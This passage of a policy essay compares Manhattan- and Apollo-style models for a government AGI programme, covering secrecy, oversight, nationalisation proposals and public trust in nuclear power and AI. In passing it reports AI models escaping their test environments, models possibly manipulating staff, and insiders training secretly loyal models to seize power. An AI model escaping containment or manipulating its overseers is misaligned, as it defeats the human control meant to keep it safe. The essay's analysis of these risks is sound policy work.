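The rival's nuclear weapons would be another obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To do so, it would have to find and destroy nearly all of an enemy's missiles and submarines before they could be launched. The Modern War Institute thinks AI might reveal submarines by, for instance, detecting tiny changes in water temperature. But AI could also help hide them, perhaps with underwater drones that imitate them.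 A leading country that trusted its AI to find every submarine would risk losing its own cities if the AI missed one.

These are good reasons to doubt that AGI would bring immediate military dominance. They apply less strongly to a superintelligence that could invent new weapons and work out how to use them, because human limits were part of what slowed adoption in the past.

### Would rivals allow a monopoly?

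Even if the first superintelligence could bring dominance, other countries might try to stop it from being built. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that a state that rushed ahead would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI and threaten its rivals' survival if it kept control. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project first, by secretly corrupting training runs or physically attacking data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it could deter any state from bidding for a monopoly.

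The threat is more practical than a preventive strike on the Soviet Union was in the 1940s, because large data centres are hard to hide and, as Harris and Harris found, can be cheap to disable.

A rival would still have to know when to act. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the Soviet test on paper filters, and even then some senior officials did not want to believe the evidence. The Modern War Institute points out that nothing comparable would reveal a superintelligence, or the moment AI began rapidly improving itself. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show the capability of the model inside. A nervous government might therefore attack a harmless project, or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one.

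The comparison with mutual assured destruction is also loose. Nuclear deterrence works as long as nobody attacks, since each side threatens only to retaliate, but deterrence by sabotage requires a state to be willing to attack first, and the victim might respond with force. Baum and colleagues, in another of the works Hatz reviews, want almost the opposite, with states threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure. If those threats were credible, sabotage would be too dangerous to carry out, so the prospect of it would not deter a bid for monopoly.

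If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, concentrating the work is a weakness of the Manhattan model. Merging the leading companies and moving their best researchers and chips to a few guarded sites would make the project easier to defend against spies, but China would also know which project to fear most and would need to attack fewer places.

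## Who would control the programme

Merging the leading companies' work would also determine who could question it. Hardly anyone could question the Manhattan Project. Almost no member of Congress knew what the money was for, and scientists who objected to using the bomb had to send their objections up the same chain of command that was preparing to drop it.

### How Congress paid for the bomb

At first officials paid for the bomb with money that Congress had voted for other purposes, including some of the Army Corps of Engineers' budget. By 1944 this was no longer enough, so they went to a few congressional leaders. The New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes the meetings in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Secretary of War Stimson, Roosevelt's science adviser Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked the House leaders to hide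 $800 million in a military spending bill and to head off any debate about it. Stimson and Bush then made the same request to leading senators without Marshall. One senator got a telephone call an hour before the meeting, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going.

The money went into a budget line called "expediting production", which gave an amount but not the real purpose. It came to more than a third of the project's total cost, and only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no questions about it. *Blank Check*, by the journalist Tim Weiner, traces the "black budget", the government's hidden spending on intelligence and weapons, to this line.

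In *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), Wellerstein gives two reasons for the deception. Congress leaked, so officials had to keep the secret from it to keep it from Germany. Bush also feared that no appropriations committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction, and Wellerstein thinks he was probably right. These reasons are the best defence of what the officials did, but they also mean that the officials avoided an open vote partly because they might have lost it.

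Two members of Congress came close to finding out about the project. Harry Truman, then a senator, questioned its expenses, but Stimson persuaded him to drop his investigation, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste, became suspicious when the Army would not let him into Oak Ridge. Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) recommended in a memo that Engel be shown rough costs for things like land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested a tour for two senators and two congressmen of outstanding discretion. Engel and a few colleagues saw Oak Ridge only after Roosevelt's death in April 1945, when the government had already spent most of the money.

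Officials could not hide the budget of an AGI programme on the same scale this way, because $130 billion a year is too much to conceal in a spending bill. But members of Congress could know that the programme existed, and vote to fund it every year, without knowing what its models could do. Edmondson thinks senior members of the national security committees generally keep secrets well. Officials can therefore brief them more easily, but the rest of Congress will find it harder to learn that something has gone wrong.

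### The scientists who objected

Secrecy also gave officials power over the scientists. Before the Army took over, Bush wrote that "practically every physicist in the country" might at some point have to come under government control, though he thought that point had not yet arrived. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, reads this as a sign that Bush saw secrecy partly as a way to control people.

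In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report for Stimson. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would need. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from other countries. But Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using it without warning. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, then told the committee that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard's petition a month later never reached Truman.

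Franck's group may have been wrong about the demonstration, but it was a problem that they had nowhere else to take their argument. They could not legally discuss it with a newspaper, a member of Congress or even most of their colleagues. After the war, when they could speak in public, many of the same scientists helped defeat a bill the War Department had written.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

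The May-Johnson bill of October 1945 would have let serving officers sit on the commission in charge of atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of security. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to testify and lobby against it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to civilians. Truman signed an amended version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

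The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members needed Senate confirmation. A committee of officers would advise it on military matters. The commission also had to keep a new joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", a large change from 1944.

The public gained much less from the law. News of the Soviet spy ring broke while Congress was debating the bill, and the final text was far stricter about secrecy than McMahon's original. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered almost all information about making atomic weapons and producing or using their fuel. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone has the idea, whether or not that person works for the government. Congress kept the category when it rewrote the law in 1954, and it still exists. A similar law for AI could make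 a graduate student's new training method a state secret before the student had told anyone.

NASA began with nearly the opposite rule. The law that created it in 1958 requires the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its work. Its budget was public, so Congress could debate it, and in 1963 Congress cut more than half a billion dollars from Kennedy's request. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, committees questioned NASA's leaders in open hearings. Senator Walter Mondale used the hearings to bring out an internal review, more than a year old, that had criticised the company building the spacecraft. NASA had not volunteered the review despite its commitment to openness, but the hearings allowed a sceptical senator to ask about it.

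### One project or several

A single secret AGI project would leave even fewer people in charge of something that might be more powerful than the bomb. The most careful treatment of this worry is Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which compares one project for the United States and its allies with several.

Forethought expects a merger to concentrate power. No Western competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have little commercial pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government than any company is now, because a president can be much more involved with one project than with five. In the worst case, a few insiders could train the models to be secretly loyal to them and use them to seize power.

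Supporters of a national project can reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Gibbons makes this point by comparing company heads to a president who can launch nuclear weapons alone. She notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and that some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. People have begun to worry about AI executives for the same reason.

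The comparison is a little unfair to the executives, who answer to boards, investors and courts. A company can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile. Gibbons's examples point towards adding people to the decision rather than moving it to the government. A national project might give control of AGI to the president, who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons.

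Forethought is unsure how a merger would affect two other things, racing and security. Western companies would stop racing one another but would lose some reasons to behave well, such as the wish to look safer than a competitor. Pooling compute could lengthen the American lead over China, but China might respond by merging its own efforts. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and would have the government's help in defending them, but China would try harder to break in.

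The paper tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It also cautions against being very confident that a merger would be good.

Part of the case against merging has weakened since then. Forethought considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the worst effects of racing between companies, but by December 2026 the federal government had responded mainly with voluntary pledges. This strengthens the case for a merger less than it might seem to because, as Forethought points out, both arrangements depend on the government doing a good job. A government that cannot regulate five companies may also be unable to run a single enormous project.

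Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first country to build AGI might in effect govern the world, it is better for a coalition of democracies to build it, under a time-limited arrangement. Allies with votes in the project could restrain an American president in ways that American officials could not, but including them would also slow the work and give spies more targets.

### Safeguards for a single project

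If there were one project, Forethought would try to limit the project's role. It might only train the base model and test that model for safety, then give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and sell. This would prevent the project from charging monopoly prices and give the public better AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse is more concerned with decisions inside the project. Besides a board, auditors and protected dissent, she wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run immediately. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. The halt would be brief unless more senior people agreed to extend it. The staff member who carried out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

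At set points, such as before training and before staff began using a new model, the technical team would have to show the board that going ahead was safe. The board could let them continue only by a supermajority, which would make starting again harder than stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to prove that going ahead is safe for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses.

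Her plan also lets the president act alone to stop a training run, but not to restart one. This reverses the rule for nuclear weapons, which lets one person start a war. It is probably the best idea in either set of proposals, because it limits the harm any one person can do, even if that person has poor judgment.

These checks would be hard to enforce. Forethought has not seen a convincing answer to what would stop a project from ignoring them "once it has huge amounts of power". Competitors restrain a company even against its will, but a government can change the rules of its own project. Congress could make such changes harder by writing the board's powers into law and funding the project in stages. It would need to do so early, while the project still depended on that funding.

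### From pledges to ownership

By late 2026 Americans had proposed nearly every degree of government control over the AI companies.

The weakest is already in place. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company is supposed to have four layers of control:

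- technical controls on what its models can do, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord followed several cases in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI escaped their test environments. It created no new legal requirements. Before the text was published, Gold and Talcott (2026) raised the question of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice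 president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The companies agreed that by the end of December each would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company hires its own auditor, and nobody outside the company can stop a release. But the security state has a part, since the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the accord.

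Legislation could give the government that power. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman is right that this threshold is high, but he overstates the point when he describes it as permission for AI to kill up to 50 people, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms acceptable. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

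### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act already lets the president give orders to AI companies. When the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, Fortune called the prospect "a sort of soft nationalization", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Soft nationalisation means state control without ownership.

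During the dispute, around 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed an open letter urging their employers not to let anyone use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. Phillip Torrone, who runs the electronics company Adafruit, compared the dispute to the atomic scientists' attempts to set conditions on the bomb. Szilard's petition, however, was secret, while this letter was online within days. AI workers can also resign and join a competitor, which they could not do if there were only one project.

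The Act might allow much more than the Pentagon threatened. Besides making companies accept contracts, it lets the president control how scarce materials and services are distributed when defence needs them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, this power could let the government take most of the chips and so shut companies out of frontier training without owning the companies. She adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court set a discouraging precedent for any president who tries it, ruling that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills because Congress had not given him the power.

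Around the time of the ultimatum, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He did not think nationalisation likely on the current trajectory, and preferred a close partnership. It is hard to know how much weight to give his remarks. In the same online session, one of his executives said that OpenAI's government contracts would not oblige it to hand over an AGI, because "we control which models we deploy". Kevin Roose, a technology journalist quoted by Futurism, worried that the Pentagon dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation.

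### Public shares and public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the large AI companies, held in a national fund. He says this would let the government share out the profits and block decisions that could harm Americans. Trump has talked about a looser "partnership", in which companies might pay dividends to the public. According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, officials have discussed companies handing over shares voluntarily, an idea that Altman first took to Trump in early 2025.

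Voting shares would give the government a say in what an AI company releases, while a right to dividends alone would not. Dividends would still give the government a financial reason to want fast releases and high profits, which is awkward if it is also supposed to regulate the company.

One of several proposals for full government ownership comes from the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that the government should take over both companies if investors lose faith in them, and split each in two. Something like a national laboratory would develop the models, with oversight from Congress, and public utilities would run the data centres. Staff would earn civil service pay, and anyone who objected could leave. Many would probably leave if private competitors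 were still hiring.

Ackerman would not wait for a crash and would pay the owners nothing. He sees the Defense Production Act as the way to do this, but it is unsuitable as it stands because it no longer includes a power to requisition property. Even under a new law, the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation for any private property it took.

Government control of AI has opponents on both the right and the left. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that any public stake, whole or partial, would leave officials choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers taxes and rules that apply to everyone. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, warns of a "corporate-government fusion" in which the government could use its control of AI to watch citizens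 and rewrite what they read. His fear is similar to Forethought's, though he comes to it from the right. On the left, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is a tool for making labour cheaper and would remain one under public ownership.

Thierer's argument is strongest where officials would have to pick technologies, which they may do badly. It is weaker on control, because taxes would leave the executives Gibbons describes with the same power to release a model, and general rules would reduce that power only if someone could enforce them before a release.

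| Option | Who could stop a release | Owner | Closest historical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September accord | The company | Private | Neither |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government, above a high threshold | Private | Neither |
| Orders under the Defense Production Act | Unclear; the president could try | Private | Manhattan, in command only |
| Bernie Sanders's bill | Government, as half-owner | Half public | Neither |
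| Schneier and Sanders | A public agency | Public | Apollo, mostly |
| Ackerman | Government | Public | Neither clearly |
| One merged secret project | Its leaders and the president | Mixed or public | Manhattan |

In both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the government paid contractors for what it wanted and owned the result. It did not buy shares in the contractors or seize them. DuPont, for example, built and ran the government's plutonium plants for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Proposals for public stakes in AI companies therefore have no precedent in either programme.

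Schneier and Sanders come closest to the Apollo model, with civilian control, open models and a Congress that can ask questions. But they reject AGI as a goal, so the agencies they propose would not be an AGI programme. Ackerman explains who should lose ownership of the companies but says much less about who should run them. Who runs them could matter just as much, since the public owned the bomb plants in 1947 but could not find out how many bombs they had made.

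## Public trust after secret and open programmes

Chessen and Martell think this kind of secrecy does lasting harm. Their example is nuclear power. They say it caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but its link with the bomb and fear of invisible radiation made the public distrust it, which greatly slowed its spread.

That history is right only if the bomb made Americans afraid of reactors, the fear made them oppose new ones, and their opposition stopped electricity companies from building them.

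### The 11 deaths

Chessen and Martell give no source or breakdown for their figure of 11 deaths, but five well-known accidents together killed that many people. A small Army reactor in Idaho exploded in 1961 and killed three servicemen, and a worker at a uranium-recovery plant in Rhode Island received a fatal dose of radiation in 1964. Steam scalded two workers to death at the Surry power station in Virginia in 1972 and four more in 1986. Falling equipment killed a worker at a power station in Arkansas in 2013. If these are the deaths they counted, only seven happened at commercial power stations, and radiation caused none of those.

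Any total this low leaves out uranium miners, hundreds of whom died of lung cancer after breathing radon underground, though much of their ore went into weapons. It also leaves out any cancers from small releases, which nobody can trace to a particular cause. Nuclear power still has a far better safety record than coal. But many opponents feared a large accident that had not happened yet, so a low death toll cannot show that their fear came from the bomb.

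### Fear of bombs and fear of reactors

If the bomb had turned Americans against nuclear power, opposition should have appeared in the 1950s, when weapons tests were in the news. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Three months later, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. Touran (2019), in *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, describes how the government tried to start a civilian industry as public understanding of fallout grew.

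Most Americans seem to have distinguished nuclear power from the bomb. In a 1957 survey, 20% thought nuclear power was almost sure to bring great benefits, another 56% thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely, and 14% doubted that people would learn to do so. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's archive of polls, reports that early worries about atomic power concerned nuclear war, not accidents or waste. Opinion was cooler by 1964, when 45% expected nuclear power to benefit mankind and 28% expected it to be a curse. But in 1976, three decades after the first atomic bombs, 48% still wanted more nuclear plants and 31% did not.

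The 1980s provide better evidence of a link. Rosa, a researcher at Washington State University, analysed 26 years of polls and found that opposition to new plants grew strongly early in that decade. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, he found that much of the change correlated with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, while the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had little effect. New fear of weapons could well have spread to reactors. But that build-up was public, so the correlation is little evidence of the effect of secrecy, and reactor costs were also soaring in those years. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* instead dates the change to Chernobyl, describing the public as ambivalent until then and firmly opposed afterwards.

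Americans had started to object to reactors near their homes before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. In June 1976, Gallup found that 45% opposed a nuclear plant in their area and 42% did not. In October 1978, a Harris poll found 56% opposed and 35% in favour. Gallup found 60% opposed just after the Three Mile Island accident and 73% after Chernobyl.

Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls taken in the ten months after the accident. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points. The lead fell to one point, recovered to 19 by August, and stood at 12 in January 1980. Yet the share of people who thought nuclear plants at least somewhat safe rose from 64% to 67%. Pollsters could move opposition by 40 points by changing how much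 the question reassured people about safety.

Answers that change so easily suggest that most people did not hold strong views. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, also finds that most Americans think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks, and that their answers mostly reflect their politics and identity. A committed minority was certainly afraid, and a minority can be enough to delay a power station.

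### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973, and placed no new orders between 1978 and the late 1990s, according to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*.

Three Mile Island is the usual explanation for why the American reactor fleet stopped growing. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the fleet's growth. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* puts more weight on the regulations that followed, which it blames for sharply raising costs at plants already under construction.

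The timing counts against both accounts of how the decline began. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that utilities made about 40% of their reactor cancellations before 1979. By then, they were also ordering very few new reactors.

The main change was that demand for electricity grew more slowly. It had grown by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities ordered reactors on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil shocks, growth fell to around 3%. A utility normally keeps 15% to 20% more capacity than it needs at peak times, but the national margin jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and was at least 30% every year until 1984. Interest rates also reached about 20%, which is ruinous for a company that has to borrow for years before it can sell any power.

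Construction costs were rising too. Some utilities had started building with as little as 10% of the design finished. A forum post, *Three Mile Island (1979) doesn't lead to decline of U.S. nuclear power*, quotes an unnamed study of 48 reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and completed before the accident. Their cost rose from $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,800–2,500. The post is a weak source, but Koomey and Hultman also describe rapidly rising costs before 1979.

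Official assessments from the period list many of the same causes. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment named uncertain demand, very high capital costs, operating problems, more regulation and growing public opposition, as quoted in Sovietologist's *Office of Technology Assessment on Nuclear Power* (2008). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, gave a similar account in 1989. It began with the oil embargo and ended with Three Mile Island, which GAO thought had solidified public opposition.

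These causes overlap, which leaves some room for Chessen and Martell's argument. Opponents could intervene in licensing hearings and go to court, and in the early 1970s they won environmental reviews and stricter safety standards that made plants slower and more expensive to build. Opposition therefore caused some of the problems recorded as "cost" or "regulation". Koomey and Hultman also point out that some of the new rules after the accident were justified, because it had revealed real weaknesses. Hultman and Koomey (2013) accept that safety concerns made the public averse to new plants, but think the industry already faced substantial economic obstacles.

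The experience of other countries suggests that an association with weapons is not enough to stop nuclear power. By 1985 reactors supplied about half the electricity in France and Belgium and more than 20% in Japan, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. Japan is the only country to have been attacked with atomic bombs, and France developed its own in secret. However, those governments had more control over their electricity industries and fewer domestic fuels than the United States, so the comparison does not rule out a smaller effect there.

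The bomb probably made some Americans more hostile to reactors, and their hostility made reactors somewhat slower and more expensive to build. But even without protests, utilities in 1975 had good reasons to cancel reactor orders.

### What the government hid

There is more direct evidence that secrecy destroys trust, and it comes mainly from the weapons programme.

| Harm | When it happened | When the public learned of it | What followed |
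|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive iodine from Hanford | Mostly 1944–51 | 1986 | Health studies, and lawsuits that lasted until 2015 |
| Plutonium injections | 1945–47 | In detail only in 1993 | A presidential apology in 1995 and a $4.8 million settlement with 12 families |
| Fallout from tests in Nevada | 1951–62 | Partly at the time, more fully in the late 1970s | An official apology and a compensation law in 1990 |

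The plutonium plants at Hanford released more than 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, compared with about 15 at Three Mile Island. The iodine settled on pasture, and children drank it in milk. In a December 1949 experiment called the "Green Run", operators deliberately released around 8,000 curies, apparently to practise detecting Soviet plutonium production from a distance. The Energy Department disclosed the releases in 1986, when it gave about 19,000 pages of records to residents and journalists who had pressed for them. In 2002 a federally funded study found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease. The study may well have been right, but many of those who had lived downwind did not believe it because the government had misled them for so long.

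The injections involved fewer people but were a worse kind of scandal. Doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, which would help protect workers. They told almost none of the patients what it was. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered officials to classify documents about human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits, using secrecy to protect its reputation rather than information about the bomb. A congressional report described the experiments in 1986 but drew little notice. They became a national scandal only after Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, identified some of the patients by name in 1993.

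People living near the Nevada test site could see the flashes and the clouds, but the Atomic Energy Commission assured them they were in no danger. In 2025, 80 years after the first bomb test, Congress extended the 1990 compensation law to New Mexicans who had lived downwind of it.

The revelations about Hanford and the injections cannot explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, because they came years after the last order. The public knew about fallout earlier, but in 1957 it had not yet put most people off nuclear power. Secrecy may have done more damage through the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs and both promoted and regulated civilian reactors. Critics doubted that it could police an industry it was trying to build, and in 1975 a separate commission took over regulation.

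An AI programme could repeat the Hanford pattern. If a secret project concealed a serious accident, it might lose no trust for decades. Officials other than those who hid the accident would eventually bear the financial cost and lose credibility.

### The Apollo 1 fire

NASA could not have hidden the Apollo 1 fire, its worst failure of the 1960s, for even a day. On 27 January 1967 a fire in the command module killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA appointed a review board almost at once, which published its report in April.

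The board found vulnerable wiring and a cabin full of flammable material and high-pressure pure oxygen, but it could not identify the exact spark. The hatch opened inwards, and the crew could not open it in time. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so no emergency team was standing by. NASA redesigned the hatch, replaced much of the flammable material and changed the cabin atmosphere on the pad. The next crew did not fly until October 1968.

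The investigation had limited independence, because NASA was investigating itself and most of the board's members worked for the government. The earlier warnings about the contractor became public only because a senator raised them. Still, Americans learned what had gone wrong in about ten weeks, whereas people near Hanford waited more than 36 years to hear about the Green Run.

It is tempting to conclude that openness saved public support for Apollo, but there was not much support to save.

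### How popular Apollo was

After Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, Gallup found only 33% in favour and 58% opposed, according to Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that this was typical of polls from the whole period. Through the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. He found a majority in favour of the government paying to send astronauts to the Moon only once, in October 1965. Even during the first landing, in July 1969, only 53% thought Apollo had been worth the cost.

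By the following year 56% thought it had not been, according to a Harris poll cited by the Pew Research Center. Yet in 1971, 81% agreed that nothing could equal watching the astronauts walk on the Moon live on television. People loved the event but resented its cost. The New Atlantis warns that pollsters changed their wording between surveys, and Launius also cautions that answers about space funding depend heavily on the question. But many differently worded polls found the same pattern, so wording alone is unlikely to explain it.

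Some people opposed Apollo because they wanted the money spent on other needs. On 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a march of poor families, with mules and a wagon, to the Kennedy Space Center. He objected to spending on the Moon while a fifth of the country lacked decent food, housing and medical care. Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, came out to meet him. Paine said he would not launch the rocket if staying on the ground would end poverty, and invited some of the families to watch. Abernathy did not change the budget, but unlike the atomic scientists who petitioned Truman, he could put his case in public to the person in charge.

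NASA was much better liked than its Moon programme. According to Launius, more than 70% of Americans had a favourable impression of the space programme in polls from 1978 to 1999, a period that includes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in 1986. He considers this unusual for a federal agency. Apollo's openness and success may have contributed to the favourable impression. For supporters of an Apollo-style AI programme, the lesson is that people can trust an agency and still not want to pay for its largest project.

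### AI in 2026

Americans already distrust AI, even without a secret national programme. In October 2026, 57% considered it bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026) and 64% thought it was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a survey the same month, 71% had no trust in big technology companies to act in society's interest over data centres, and 59% had none in the national government (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026).

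Many people who distrust AI use it anyway. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 45% trusted AI tools to give them accurate information, but 56% used them at least once a week. This counts against Chessen and Martell's premise that people adopt only technology they trust. Distrust seems to lead people to demand rules more than to avoid AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent users.

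The public does not much trust the government but wants it to have power over AI companies. Verasight found that 49% would give the government the final say in disputes over AI safety, while 15% would give it to the companies. Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake had 69% support when the question named no sponsor and 64% when it named him. When Navigator Research let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the companies.

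A programme on the Manhattan model would start from a weak position on public trust. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted in February during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, found that only 14% named the military as the institution they most trusted on AI decisions, the same share as for AI companies. More people opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply than supported it (45% to 35%), though most Republicans were in favour. Verasight found that 89% wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, which a secret programme could not do.

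A foreign threat could change this. Gallup found in 2025 that 39% supported developing autonomous AI weapons, but 53% did if other countries built them first. So far, China is not the public's main concern about AI. In the Verasight poll, 25% were very concerned about the United States falling behind China, compared with 46% about AI that people could no longer control.

The Apollo model better matches the public's wish to see test results, but the public is unlikely to be enthusiastic about its cost. In an undated Public First poll, more Americans called extra government funding for AI research a bad idea than a good one. A crash programme of either kind would also conflict with the public's preference for safety over speed. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of respondents would keep safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first.

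Both models would also need data centres, which more Americans oppose having nearby than nuclear plants. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found lower opposition to data centres, at 49%, but only 21% support. Opponents in Gallup's poll mostly mentioned water, electricity, pollution and the effect on their neighbourhood. Neither publishing a programme's research nor moving the programme under the Army would answer those objections.

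Public support for nuclear power eventually recovered, but it took four decades. Bisconti Research (2026), which has long polled for the nuclear industry, puts support at a record three-quarters of the public, up from about half in 1983, but a majority still opposes having a reactor nearby. Apollo could go ahead without being popular because NASA needed little from the public beyond money from Congress. An AGI programme that has to put data centres in many places will need permits from local officials, whose voters may be as hostile as those who were turning against nuclear plants in 1978.

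## Economic benefits and the spread of the technology

Local opposition might soften if people expected to gain from the programme. Chessen and Martell think a programme on the Apollo model would enrich society more than one on the Manhattan model. A programme could do this by developing something that other people find a use for, placing orders that help a young industry grow, or training people who later work elsewhere. Secret military programmes have also done all three.

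### Spin-offs and trained people

Digital flight control is one of Apollo's spin-offs. In 1972 NASA engineers installed an Apollo guidance computer in a Navy fighter, which became the first aircraft to fly under digital control without a mechanical backup. Airliners now use the same principle. Tang, Velcro and Teflon are often called Apollo spin-offs too, but all three existed before the programme, and NASA only helped make them well known.

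The Manhattan Project's spin-offs were at least as important. Its reactors could make radioactive isotopes for medicine, and Oak Ridge sent its first shipment to a cancer hospital in St. Louis in August 1946. Nuclear power grew out of the same research. The wartime laboratories at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Chicago became permanent national laboratories, which now do much civilian science. The Energy Department helped start the Human Genome Project partly because its laboratories had spent decades studying how radiation damages genes. But the public saw few of these benefits until the government relaxed its control, and companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

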